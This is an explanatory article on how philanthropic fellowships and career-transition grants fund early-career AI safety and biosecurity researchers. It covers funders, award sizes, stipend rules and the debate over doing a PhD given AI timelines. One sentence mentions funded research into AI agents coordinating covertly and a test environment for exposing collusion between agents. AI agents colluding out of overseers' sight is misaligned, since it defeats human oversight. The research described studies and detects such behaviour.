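# How philanthropic fellowships and scholarships build researchers for AI safety and other long-term risk work

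## Who pays early-career researchers in these fields, and why

A few philanthropic organisations pay individual students, researchers and professionals to prepare for work on global catastrophic risks, threats of worldwide harm such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. Depending on the award, the money covers tuition, rent, computing time or a few months away from a job. Most of the programmes support work on AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Others support biosecurity, the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks, natural or man-made, and limiting their damage.

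Funders call such spending field-building because it aims to increase the number and skill of the people working on a problem, whereas an ordinary research grant pays for the work itself. The fields are young. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. It notes in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* that even now relatively few people research global catastrophic risks or work full-time to prevent them.

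### Why pay a person

In 2022 Open Philanthropy had plenty of money for these causes but too few people to use it well. Claire Zabel's team there belonged to the longtermist wing of effective altruism ("EA"), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Longtermists give great weight to the far future. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), Zabel wrote that most of the projects she wanted to see were short of suitable people, and that the small number of grantmakers limited how much of the available money could be given out.

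If able people's time is scarcer than money, a funder should look at how much good work it gets per hour of that time and accept a worse return per dollar. Zabel compared two things Open Philanthropy could fund: career advisers at 80,000 Hours, who spend their working hours helping people rethink their careers, and scholarships, which make the same careers cheaper and more attractive but take little staff time. She expected scholarships to achieve less per dollar but more per hour, and her team opened several such programmes. She had weaker evidence that field-building worked at all. People already doing work that her advisers rated highly had reported that projects Open Philanthropy funded helped them get there, but this leaves out everyone who had the same help and ended up elsewhere.

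Early-career grants appeal to funders financially because a recipient may work in the field for many years. If a grant costs G, a share p of grants bring in a person who would otherwise have done something else, and that person stays for T years, then each added year of work costs the funder G / (p × T). The 84 awards in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* total $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. Suppose, for illustration, that one grant in five succeeds and the recipient stays for twenty years. Each added year then costs the funder about $16,000, far less than a researcher's salary, which somebody still has to pay. If only one grant in twenty succeeds, each added year costs $63,000.

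T is as uncertain as p, and has lately become the harder of the two to deal with. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written by its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking, says that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, may arrive within the next few years. If only the next three years of work count, the one-in-five grant costs $105,000 per added year, and a five-year doctorate is worth only what the student produces before finishing it. But Coefficient Giving holds that most of its work is worth doing on long timelines too, and it still says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

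Zabel saw many more applicants than jobs at effective altruist organisations, but also stiff competition among those organisations for the most promising hires. So the shortage is of people whom employers want to hire. A grant to an individual helps if it turns an interested person into someone employers want, or if it lets somebody who is already able afford to switch, but it adds nothing if the person would remain unhired anyway.

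Funders' favourite success story is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research training programme. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger describes how Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Berger discloses that his wife works there. The story shows that a small early grant can help start a large programme, but he picked it with hindsight from a decade of grants, and it concerns an organisation rather than an individual. The benefits of individual awards are less visible and spread over many employers. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives the example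 of the government AI safety institutes, which had to find hundreds of people with technical and policy knowledge. It says many of those recruits had built their experience in grant-supported fellowships and research programmes, but doesn't give a count.

### Three forms of support

A newcomer to these fields first reads around the subject or takes an introductory course, then tests their interest with some months of study or a small project. They next do supervised work in a degree, an internship or a training programme, and then take a first full-time job. Some people go on to lead a team or a university group. People at every stage build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let them do more useful work later.

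Alexandra Souly, one of the recipients profiled in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, went through most of these stages. She was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course on AI. A grant then let her leave her job, study over a summer and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She went on to intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and then joined Britain's AI Security Institute, where she tests the safeguards of leading models. Few people progress this directly, and a funder naturally chooses its more successful recipients to profile.

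A PhD fellowship is a multi-year award that pays a doctoral student's tuition, living costs or research costs, depending on the funder. The student remains in a university department and answers to a supervisor there, so the funder supports several years of work but has little say over what the student does each day.

Career transition grants are shorter and less structured. Each is a one-off payment that lets a person study, explore or retrain full-time before taking a job in the field. BlueDot Impact gives between $20,000 and $200,000 and doesn't allow recipients to have a side job. It generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD because it considers a degree a less direct route into the field for most people. Coefficient Giving's programme for individuals pays for graduate degrees as well as three or six months of independent study, so it covers two of the forms of funding.

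In a mentored research programme, participants spend a few months on a project with an experienced researcher and usually receive a stipend. MATS is the standard example. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered ten weeks with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and added a biosecurity track. For summer 2027, MATS promises a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. Donors pay the organisation rather than the participant, which matters when adding up what funders spend on individuals.

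### The funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 as Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017). It adopted its current name on 18 November 2025 and linked the change to its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Those donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals. Good Ventures remains its largest funding partner. Individuals apply to its Career Development and Transition Funding (CDTF), which in July 2026 accepted applications at any time from people in any country. For some weeks from May 2026, BlueDot Impact helped evaluate applications, but Coefficient Giving made the final decisions.

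EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, distributes money from many donors. From 2017 it ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects. In 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back and close it, as they announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds has since opened a Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin, which also considers individuals. The new fund started with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's balance, and the other $2.8 million or so was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects.

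The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy and grantmaking organisation founded in 2014, owes most of its funds to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He made a large unconditional gift in 2021, part of which FLI keeps as an endowment. According to FLI's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, and drew on its reserves to do so. It takes no money from AI companies. FLI began its PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in 2021, but they are now on hold. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* states that FLI will accept no applications in the autumn of 2026 and gives no date for reopening them.

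The Cooperative AI Foundation has a narrower purpose, supporting research on how AI systems, people and institutions can cooperate. Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit that gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, committed $15 million to it. Macroscopic also invests, and the EA Forum lists early stakes in Anthropic among its past investments. The fellowship's donor therefore has a history in the AI industry, whereas FLI does not take that industry's money. The foundation named 14 PhD fellows for 2026, and applications for the next round close on 20 December 2026 (*2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*).

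BlueDot Impact, based in Britain, became known for its online courses and now also makes grants. Besides career transition grants, it offers rapid grants of up to $20,000 for a project, an event or a trial of an idea, and larger grants for media work and new organisations. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 rapid grants made by November 2026, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each. Applicants do not need to have taken one of its courses.

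Several of these organisations share the same donors. Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot general support in 2023 and again in the grant described in *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024*. It supported MATS from the start, and it pays for much of 80,000 Hours, which directs people to all the others. A newcomer can therefore take a free course, get careers advice, attend a training programme and win a grant, all funded by the same two donors. FLI and the Cooperative AI Foundation are the clearest exceptions, and both mainly fund people who want a research degree or already have one.

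### How much money, and how little goes straight to individuals

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026. This AI funding has grown faster than its chief executive, Alexander Berger, foresaw. In March he warned in the Coefficient Giving letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

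Other totals measure different things. Grants from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. 80,000 Hours puts all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at over $400 million, presumably because that figure includes more programmes.

Direct grants to individuals are small by comparison. Open Philanthropy reported a total of $6,725,013 for individuals' career development and transition plans from 2022 to 2024. That is about $2.2 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of what it committed to AI safety and biosecurity in 2024. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is about 24 times the three-year total for individuals.

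The $6.7 million is probably not the full total. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, a database of grant records, has a separate entry from February 2022 for about $4.8 million over two years, also for early-career individuals. If the two amounts do not overlap, the share is roughly 2 per cent. Far more reaches individuals through organisations, as stipends at MATS, wages at research groups, or advice and training. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded some $13 million to 28 organisations through a call run by its fund for effective giving and careers, nearly twice what it had reported for individuals over three years.

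Staff time explains part of the gap, and it complicates Zabel's case for scholarships. Scholarships don't require a careers adviser's time, but somebody has to read the applications. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. To give out that much in awards the size of BlueDot's career-transition grants, the same person would have to approve about 475 in the year, or nine a week, and reject many more.

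## PhD fellowships

A doctoral award funds a student for several years through a single decision, which suits a funder that is short of grantmakers. It is also one of the most expensive ways to support one person. Between 2018 and 2022, Open Philanthropy chose 41 students for its Open Phil AI Fellowship at an average cost of about $217,000 each, more than three times BlueDot's average career transition grant.

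### From application to renewal

An applicant has to compete successfully for both a university place and funding at about the same time. Many machine learning departments close applications around 15 December for a start the following September, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a guide for junior AI safety researchers from late 2024. Applicants need three referees, a statement of purpose that names possible supervisors, and about $80 in application fees for each university. Funders set their deadlines in the same few weeks. For its 2026 awards, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and short answers by 16 November 2025, and aimed to decide by the end of January. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered to refund shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes.

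A funder may well decide before the universities do, so an award to a new student depends on admission. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays only once the student has enrolled, and it asks the university to confirm the enrolment and any living stipend the student already has. Students partway through a doctorate can also apply.

A full award covers tuition and fees, a living stipend and a research budget. In its last call, which Asya Bergal announced in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), Open Philanthropy offered tuition, $40,000 a year for living costs and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists the same two amounts for students in the United States, Britain and Canada, with the stipend adjusted to local conditions elsewhere. Other awards only top up a student's existing funding. The Cooperative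 AI Foundation, for example, raises support for living costs to a ceiling of $40,000, so a student whose university already pays $25,000 receives $15,000.

Open Philanthropy also planned gatherings for its fellows once or twice a year, and FLI invited its fellows to events online and in person. These meetings matter because a student may be the only person in the department who works on AI safety. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is excellent for learning to get research ideas to work but teaches very little about whether the results matter for safety. They advise students to learn that at specialist workshops or by working from an AI safety hub.

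The Cooperative AI Foundation renews each award annually for up to three years, as long as the student still works on cooperative AI, even if the project has changed. Open Philanthropy promised up to five years of funding and FLI promised five, both with a possible extension. Students with a CDTF grant must tell Coefficient Giving about any other income and any change in their enrolment, and it may then change the grant's amount or length.

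### What the money changes for a student

Many doctoral students are paid from money that their professor has raised for a particular project, or teach to earn their stipend. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former student who quit a doctorate in Germany, describes how academics compete for grants by proposing work they think a committee will fund, and how some then hire students to do that work. In effect, the committee has chosen the student's topic before the student arrives. Students with a fellowship that covers their stipend and tuition can suggest a subject that none of the professor's grants covers, and they have more time because they don't need to teach.

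Coefficient Giving normally wants to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere, but it will also consider a student whose existing funding restricts the research topic or requires teaching. Cecil Abungu, who studies law and AI at Cambridge, received a CDTF grant for his doctorate in late 2021. He also works for a programme that trains African researchers in AI governance. He told the funder that without the grant he would probably have had to take other work to pay for his studies.

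A student on a fellowship still has a supervisor, and will probably drop an idea the supervisor hates, whoever pays the stipend. Gleave and his co-authors are more optimistic and say that a student with a hands-off supervisor can work on pretty much any topic. Both accounts can be true of different laboratories. The award is therefore most useful to a student whose supervisor is sympathetic to safety work but has grants only for other research.

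It also leaves the student short of computing power. The $10,000 research budget has to cover travel as well, and is less than half of what MATS promises each participant for computing in a single summer.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and at first concentrated on building institutions and bringing experts into the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) advertised Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship to full-time doctoral students in any country with an interest in any topic within AI. Applicants did not have to propose a safety project, but Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research.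 It let the fellows work out which research would help most.

The first class covered a broad range of research. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists Noam Brown, who had created the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker; Felix Berkenkamp, who worked on robots that learn safely; and Jon Gauthier, who modelled how people acquire language.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share selected | Total award | Cost per fellow |
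|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 180 | 7 | about 3.9% | $1.135 million | $162,000 |
| 2019 | over 175 | 8 | about 4.6% | $2.325 million | $291,000 |
| 2020 | over 380 | 10 | about 2.6% | $2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1.3 million | $260,000 |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | unknown | $1.84 million | $167,000 |

Applications roughly doubled between Open Philanthropy's second and third classes of PhD fellows. In 2021 the number of fellows halved while applications kept rising, so about one applicant in 80 received a fellowship, a far smaller share than MATS admits.

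All the totals are estimates because future tuition fees and exchange rates were unknown. The published records also differ for two of the classes. For 2018, the table follows Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, while Open Philanthropy's figure of $1.245 million would raise the cost per fellow to $178,000. For 2021, Open Philanthropy reports $1 million for four fellows but profiles five people. Good Ventures reports $1.3 million for five, which matches the profiles.

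Under the terms of the last two calls, five years of support would have cost $250,000 per student before tuition. Three of the five classes averaged less than that per student, even with tuition included. One reason is that funding began in the year of selection and, under the 2020 call, stopped at the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, so a student selected in the second year received at most four years of support. Adam Gleave was already in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class.

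That class was also cheaper because Open Philanthropy and FLI each paid half for Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin, who held both organisations' fellowships. If the $1.84 million is Open Philanthropy's share alone, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half full awards at about $216,000 each. FLI's contribution would then explain most of the apparent fall in cost since 2021.

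The class of 2022, whose call for applications closed on 29 October 2021, was the last. *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's list of these grants, showed no later class as of November 2025 and gives no reason. Open Philanthropy probably no longer needed a separate programme. It had launched the forerunner of CDTF in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study, and by the end of 2021 that programme was funding doctorates such as Abungu's. This explanation is an inference from the dates and the two programmes' rules. The fellowship welcomed students who already had funding, so some of its money went towards providing a community for people who would have done a PhD anyway. CDTF can turn such students down, and it covers law and policy as well as machine learning.

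### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

FLI's fellowship, run with the Beneficial AI Foundation, required a much firmer commitment to safety. It was for students who planned to work on what FLI calls AI existential safety. That means either analysing the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or doing technical research that could help reduce the risk to a very low level. Preventing driverless car crashes didn't qualify, nor did making AI systems more capable in general, unless the work was part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Many of the first Open Phil AI Fellows would have struggled to qualify with the research they were doing at the time.

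Current doctoral students could apply if they would otherwise have lacked funding for such research. FLI paid tuition and fees for five years, plus the $40,000 stipend and the $10,000 research fund, so a full award cost as much as Open Philanthropy's. Fellows also had to accept a condition about later jobs at certain AI companies.

The first round attracted almost 100 applications. According to the Future of Life Institute, a panel of 25 academics picked eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. The success rate was therefore about 9 per cent, several times the rate for the Open Phil AI Fellowship a year earlier, although the narrower subject probably discouraged many people from applying. Open Philanthropy shared the costs of five of the eight students, so the two funders backed 14 different people in 2022 rather than 19.

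Later classes were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute lists three fellows for 2023, two for 2024 and two for 2025, which brings the total to 15. Another round closed on 21 November 2025.

The autumn 2026 pause covers all of FLI's fellowship programmes, including those for postdoctoral researchers and for doctoral students of US-China AI governance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*. FLI says it wants to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction. It praises past fellows' achievements and does not cite cost or results as reasons for the pause. Because classes had only two fellows, the pause removes few places, but it closes the only one of these fellowships that reserved full five-year funding for research on existential risk from AI. Students hoping to start in September 2027 will have to look elsewhere.

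### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

Of the three funders, only the Cooperative AI Foundation still takes applications for a doctoral fellowship, and its offer has become less generous to most fellows. In its first call, which closed in October 2024, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition where a student needed it. It would not cover fees that the university or supervisor would normally have paid.

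For 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation split the award into two levels. All fellows receive yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, travel to the foundation's events, and access to its researchers. Only those named as Scholars also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for at most three years. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, a success rate of 5.8 per cent. Applications rose by 35 per cent, which implies about 178 the year before. Scholars ranked in the top 1 per cent of applicants, so there can be only two or three.

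The summary of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2027 call lists computing, conference and wellbeing budgets and a community of researchers, but doesn't mention a stipend or tuition. That would suit most of the 14 people the foundation chose last time. Nine described themselves as already being doctoral students, and one of them, Annie Ulichney at Berkeley, holds a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. An applicant with a university place but no funding needs another source of money for living costs.

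The fellowships also focus narrowly on problems that involve several agents, especially agents with different goals, and the foundation generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. One new fellow will study the internal circuits that let AI agents coordinate covertly. Another is building a test environment in which decoy agents try to expose collusion.

### Five years of study when advanced AI may be close

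BlueDot Impact generally refuses to fund degrees, though it invites applicants to explain why theirs might be an exception. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's examples of people it would fund include a final-year undergraduate who wants a machine learning PhD in order to work on AI safety. BlueDot objects that degrees are an indirect route. This objection doesn't mention AI timelines (estimates of when transformative AI will arrive), but an indirect route is a bigger drawback when time is short.

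Gleave and colleagues make the best case for the degree. Their main author, Adam Gleave, is a former fellow who now employs researchers in the field as founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI. He argues that a PhD is useful for research leads, who come up with new research agendas, judge which ideas deserve months of work and eventually supervise others, though he doesn't think most people in AI safety need one. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but a good supervisor can often tell within a week that it won't work. A student who hears that judgement and the reasons for it every week learns far faster than someone working alone. The student also has three to five years of fairly secure funding, enough to try two or more risky projects. An engineer at an AI company learns to carry out research faster than a doctoral student does, but usually works on other people's ideas.

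In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student describes a different experience. Projects ran for months or years before anyone knew whether they had worked. A supervisor with many students might offer one meeting a week and not be an expert in the subject. The former student argues that companies and non-profits give newcomers more frequent feedback and a team to learn from. Academics are also far from the most advanced models. They often cannot inspect these models, lack the computing power for large experiments, and find out late, if at all, which safety problems the companies have run into. They may therefore spend years on a problem that doesn't matter to anyone building AI. Many PhD students also become unhappy, as Gleave concedes.

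Much of this disagreement depends on who supervises the student. Gleave warns that students learn much less among mediocre researchers, and his critic says that a great mentor outweighs the other differences between workplaces. The computing problem also depends on the project. The critic calls it "a medium-sized deal", because students can study the internal workings of small models, build tests or try to break a model's safeguards without training anything large. A funder that takes both views seriously would closely examine the laboratory as well as the student.

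Timelines are harder to settle, but some arithmetic shows how much depends on them. Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each coming year, and that research counts only if somebody does it before then. A person can start now and produce one unit of useful research a year. Or they can take a five-year doctorate, produce a units a year during it, and m units a year afterwards. If s is the chance that more than five years remain, the doctorate does better when

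a × (1 − s) + m × s > 1.

If there is an even chance of transformative AI within ten years, s is about 0.71. To be worthwhile, a doctorate during which the student produces nothing useful must make them at least 1.4 times as productive afterwards. The required multiple rises to 2 for an even chance within five years, and to 5.7 for an even chance within two. If the student does half a unit of useful work a year during the degree, the three multiples fall to 1.2, 1.5 and 3.3. Good training could plausibly make a researcher one and a half times as useful, but a fivefold increase is harder to believe.

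Gleave accepts the general point. He thinks a research lead takes about five years to develop, so the PhD route looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within that time, but much better if it is ten years away. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* puts more weight on whether a person is suited to the degree. But it also concedes that short timelines are more likely if today's leading methods are enough to reach human-level AI, and that those methods are the hardest for academics to study.

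Funders now expect highly capable AI sooner than they did. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called it plausible that AI would outperform people in nearly all intellectual fields within a decade or two. Coefficient Giving now speaks of the next few years. A student who applies to PhD programs in December 2026 will start in September 2027 and finish a five-year degree in 2032. A funder who takes the shorter estimate seriously should not pay for that degree mainly as training.

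There are still reasons to fund a PhD. The calculation assumes that the applicant could do useful research straight away, but many can't get the job that would let them. The late-2024 guide to applying, written largely for people who had finished a programme such as MATS and had no firm plans, argues that a PhD gives them more stability and support than a string of short grants for independent work. Even the critic accepts that a PhD student interested in safety can add a person to the field, because the university place might otherwise go to somebody with no such interest, whereas an AI safety organisation that loses one candidate will usually hire another with the same interests.

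Students can also leave. The guide describes applying as a low-commitment way to keep the option open, since applicants can decide nearly a year later whether to start and can quit if something better comes up. The critic, who did quit, agrees that more students should quit, but found that many stay because leaving feels like failure. Funders can make leaving easier by renewing support one year at a time and making clear that leaving early for useful work is a good result.

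Short timelines also favour funding students who are already well into their degrees. A fourth-year student with a suitable supervisor has done most of the training and can use a grant to drop teaching or change topic at once, whereas an incoming student needs years of support before the training becomes useful. CDTF can judge this case by case, and BlueDot leaves room for exceptions. The standard five-year package that Open Philanthropy and FLI used to offer made most sense when both funders expected to have enough time for new students to finish their training.

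## Grants for study, retraining and changing careers

A software engineer who wants to move into AI safety may need only a few months off work or a master's degree, and a PhD fellowship pays for neither. Three programmes have made shorter grants for this: Coefficient Giving's CDTF, the LTFF of EA Funds and BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants. The LTFF closed in August 2026, but its managers explained their decisions in much more detail than the other two funders have, so their reports are still the best guide to how a grantmaker sets the size of a grant.

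### What each programme pays for

CDTF has the widest scope. Besides degrees and independent study, Coefficient Giving will pay for unpaid internships, postdoctoral work, professional certificates, online courses and sabbaticals. Its examples of suitable applicants include a software engineer who needs three months to earn information security certificates, a computational biologist who wants four months to learn to screen synthetic DNA orders, and a professor who would take a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute to AI safety.

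Mathieu Putz, who worked on the Open Philanthropy team that ran the programme, said CDTF awards were one-off grants by default, though people can come back with a new plan. Most awards lasted less than a year, and PhDs were the main exception. He guessed that most recipients could find a paid position within a year, but gave no count. Cecil Abungu, whose doctorate CDTF supports, had already received a grant in early 2020 to move from constitutional law to AI governance. He spent six months of that year at what is now the Institute for Law and AI and six with a team at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

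Open Philanthropy's spending on early-career individuals rose quickly at first. It committed about $1.77 million in February 2021 and about $4.83 million a year later, each over two years. It didn't say how many people shared either sum, so outsiders can't work out an average grant.

*April 2023*, a report to the LTFF's donors (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), states that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Grants averaged about $37,200 and ranged from $800 for a master's admission fee to $401,537 for a new academic group at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Four large grants to organisations and events, including the one for the new group, made up about a tenth of the money. Without them, the average falls to about $34,000. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since the fund began in 2017, worth just under $35 million in total,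 or roughly $42,000 each.

BlueDot Impact's average of about $63,000 is much higher than the LTFF's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The LTFF's average includes many small awards for things like a computer or a plane ticket, whereas BlueDot sends anyone who wants less than $20,000 to its Rapid Grants. Pooling BlueDot's 84 career transition grants with its 1,359 rapid grants lowers its average to about $6,700.

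BlueDot's first 77 Rapid Grants came to just over $50,000, about $650 each. Most of the money went on computing for people who were testing models or repeating published safety experiments. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and later to $20,000. The grants can now cover living costs too, so someone who only wants a month or two to try out the field can apply with a form that takes fifteen minutes.

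### Applying

The CDTF application requires little writing. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a two-page CV, university transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Some also have a short video interview. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and may decide sooner for applicants with a deadline.

Prospective students usually have to apply for funding before they know which universities will take them, so Coefficient Giving lets them include several similar degrees in one application. Someone choosing between law school and a master's in public policy for the same government career can submit a single application. Degrees meant for different careers, such as one from a policy school and a history PhD, need separate applications.

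BlueDot's application form takes about 45 minutes and asks more about what the applicant has already done. Applicants link to their strongest work, set out milestones, and explain how the work could eventually reduce the risk of a catastrophe. BlueDot may then ask a follow-up question, contact a reference or consult an expert. It interviews the applicants it is seriously considering and usually decides in about two weeks.

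An earlier, looser version of the programme served people in BlueDot Impact's own network. BlueDot asked for a one- or two-page proposal with a rough plan for talking to people, trying short projects and applying for jobs, and warned against "six months alone with a laptop". It now asks for milestones and decision points, and expects a grant to produce something valuable even if the original plan fails. These requirements make a grant easier to judge afterwards, and they favour applicants who already know enough to name a worthwhile piece of work.

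The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and most of the fund's managers had other jobs. Delays hurt applicants more than they hurt the funder. EA Funds argues that people who can't get money in time may settle for a safer option, such as a PhD or a secure job where they would achieve less.

Under the terms Coefficient Giving set in May 2026, BlueDot's help with CDTF applications should have ended during the summer. It probably did, but applicants can't be sure, because Coefficient Giving has announced neither an extension nor an end. The arrangement was odd for people who wanted to study, because BlueDot is reluctant to fund degrees. When people apply, they agree that Coefficient Giving may share their application with outside advisers.

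### How grantmakers set the amount

Neither Coefficient Giving nor BlueDot publishes a formula. BlueDot agrees the amount and length of each grant based on the person's plan and needs. The LTFF explained its method in an appendix to the April 2023 report by Caleb Parikh, who directed EA Funds.

The manager handling an application first estimated what the person would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live during the grant. The manager then compared the request with 70 per cent of that salary. If the two were close, the applicant got what they had asked for. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, taking into account things like the person's track record. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the result. So for a grant of n months and an industry salary of W a year, the reference point was

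stipend = 0.7 × W × n / 12.

Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, used the same 30 per cent discount. He also thought that self-employed people should generally get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, because they pay for things an employer would normally cover, such as health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Together, these adjustments give a self-employed recipient between 84 and 98 per cent of the industry salary (0.7 × 1.2 and 0.7 × 1.4), before these expenses.

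The illustrative budget below assumes a software engineer who could earn $120,000 a year and wants six months to retrain. It sets the self-employment supplement at 30 per cent, the middle of Habryka's range. The two expenses, $1,500 for rented computing and $1,600 for a trip to a conference, match real LTFF grants.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six months' industry pay | $60,000 |
| 30 per cent discount | −$18,000 |
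| 30 per cent supplement for self-employment | +$12,600 |
| Rented computing | +$1,500 |
| One conference trip | +$1,600 |
| Total request | $57,700 |

If the engineer uses the ends of Habryka's range instead, the total is $53,500 or $61,900. Under Parikh's plain 70 per cent rule, the engineer would ask for $45,100. The engineer pays income tax out of whichever sum they receive.

Most real stipends were smaller. In a sample of 21 six-month stipends to individuals from the LTFF's list, the median was $28,875, and only four exceeded the $54,600 that the engineer in the example would receive before expenses. Location explains some of the difference. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research, and planned to start a group in Buenos Aires during that time. Gergely Szucs received $70,000 to write an overview of alignment research and begin contributing to it.

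The rule also pushed amounts down. Managers were more willing to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low, so applicants who asked for modest sums often got no more than that. Habryka had wanted a simple standard partly so that applicants could work out a reasonable figure themselves, but it only helps those who have heard of it.

The LTFF approved $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, who had received three earlier grants of about $30,000 each. Habryka explained his two adjustments in his account of this award. Reversing them implies an industry salary of $224,000 to $262,000.

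### Are the stipends too high?

Parikh defended the amounts by pointing out that some recipients could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. He expected lower grants to push some of them into industry. Recipients also lacked the office, health insurance and job security that an employer provides.

His argument is strongest for established researchers. Someone who spends six months learning machine learning is not yet doing work that a company would pay for, so it is unclear what counts as "similar work in industry". A manager could use the person's current salary, which is what it would take to persuade them to leave their job, or the starting salary in the job they hope to get. These may differ greatly for a senior engineer who wants to become a junior researcher.

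One commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the EA Forum copy of the report, liked its openness but was troubled by the size of the grants. He wrote that his organisation could treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda for the $100,000 that one person might receive for six months' work on AI safety. The closest grant in the report is $98,000 to Jeffrey Ladish, which also had to cover the costs of starting an organisation, and the median six-month stipend was less than a third of that. But the commenter's objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, since at $2 a patient even the median stipend would treat more than 14,000 people. A donor who finds that comparison decisive will not be persuaded by a 30 per cent discount, because the disagreement is about whether AI safety should get the money at all.

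When the report came out, Habryka himself was undecided about how much funders should pay. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism, had collapsed in November 2022, and many projects could no longer pay what they had before. He thought it plausible that funders should pay substantially less and accept losing many talented people, so that a future shock would do less damage.

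### Supervision and reports

BlueDot's recipients have by far the most contact with their funder after the money arrives. They send a short weekly update on what they produced, what they learned, how their thinking changed and their progress against milestones. They also talk regularly with a staff member about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. At the end they write a short report on their work and next steps, and BlueDot may contact them later to see how things turned out.

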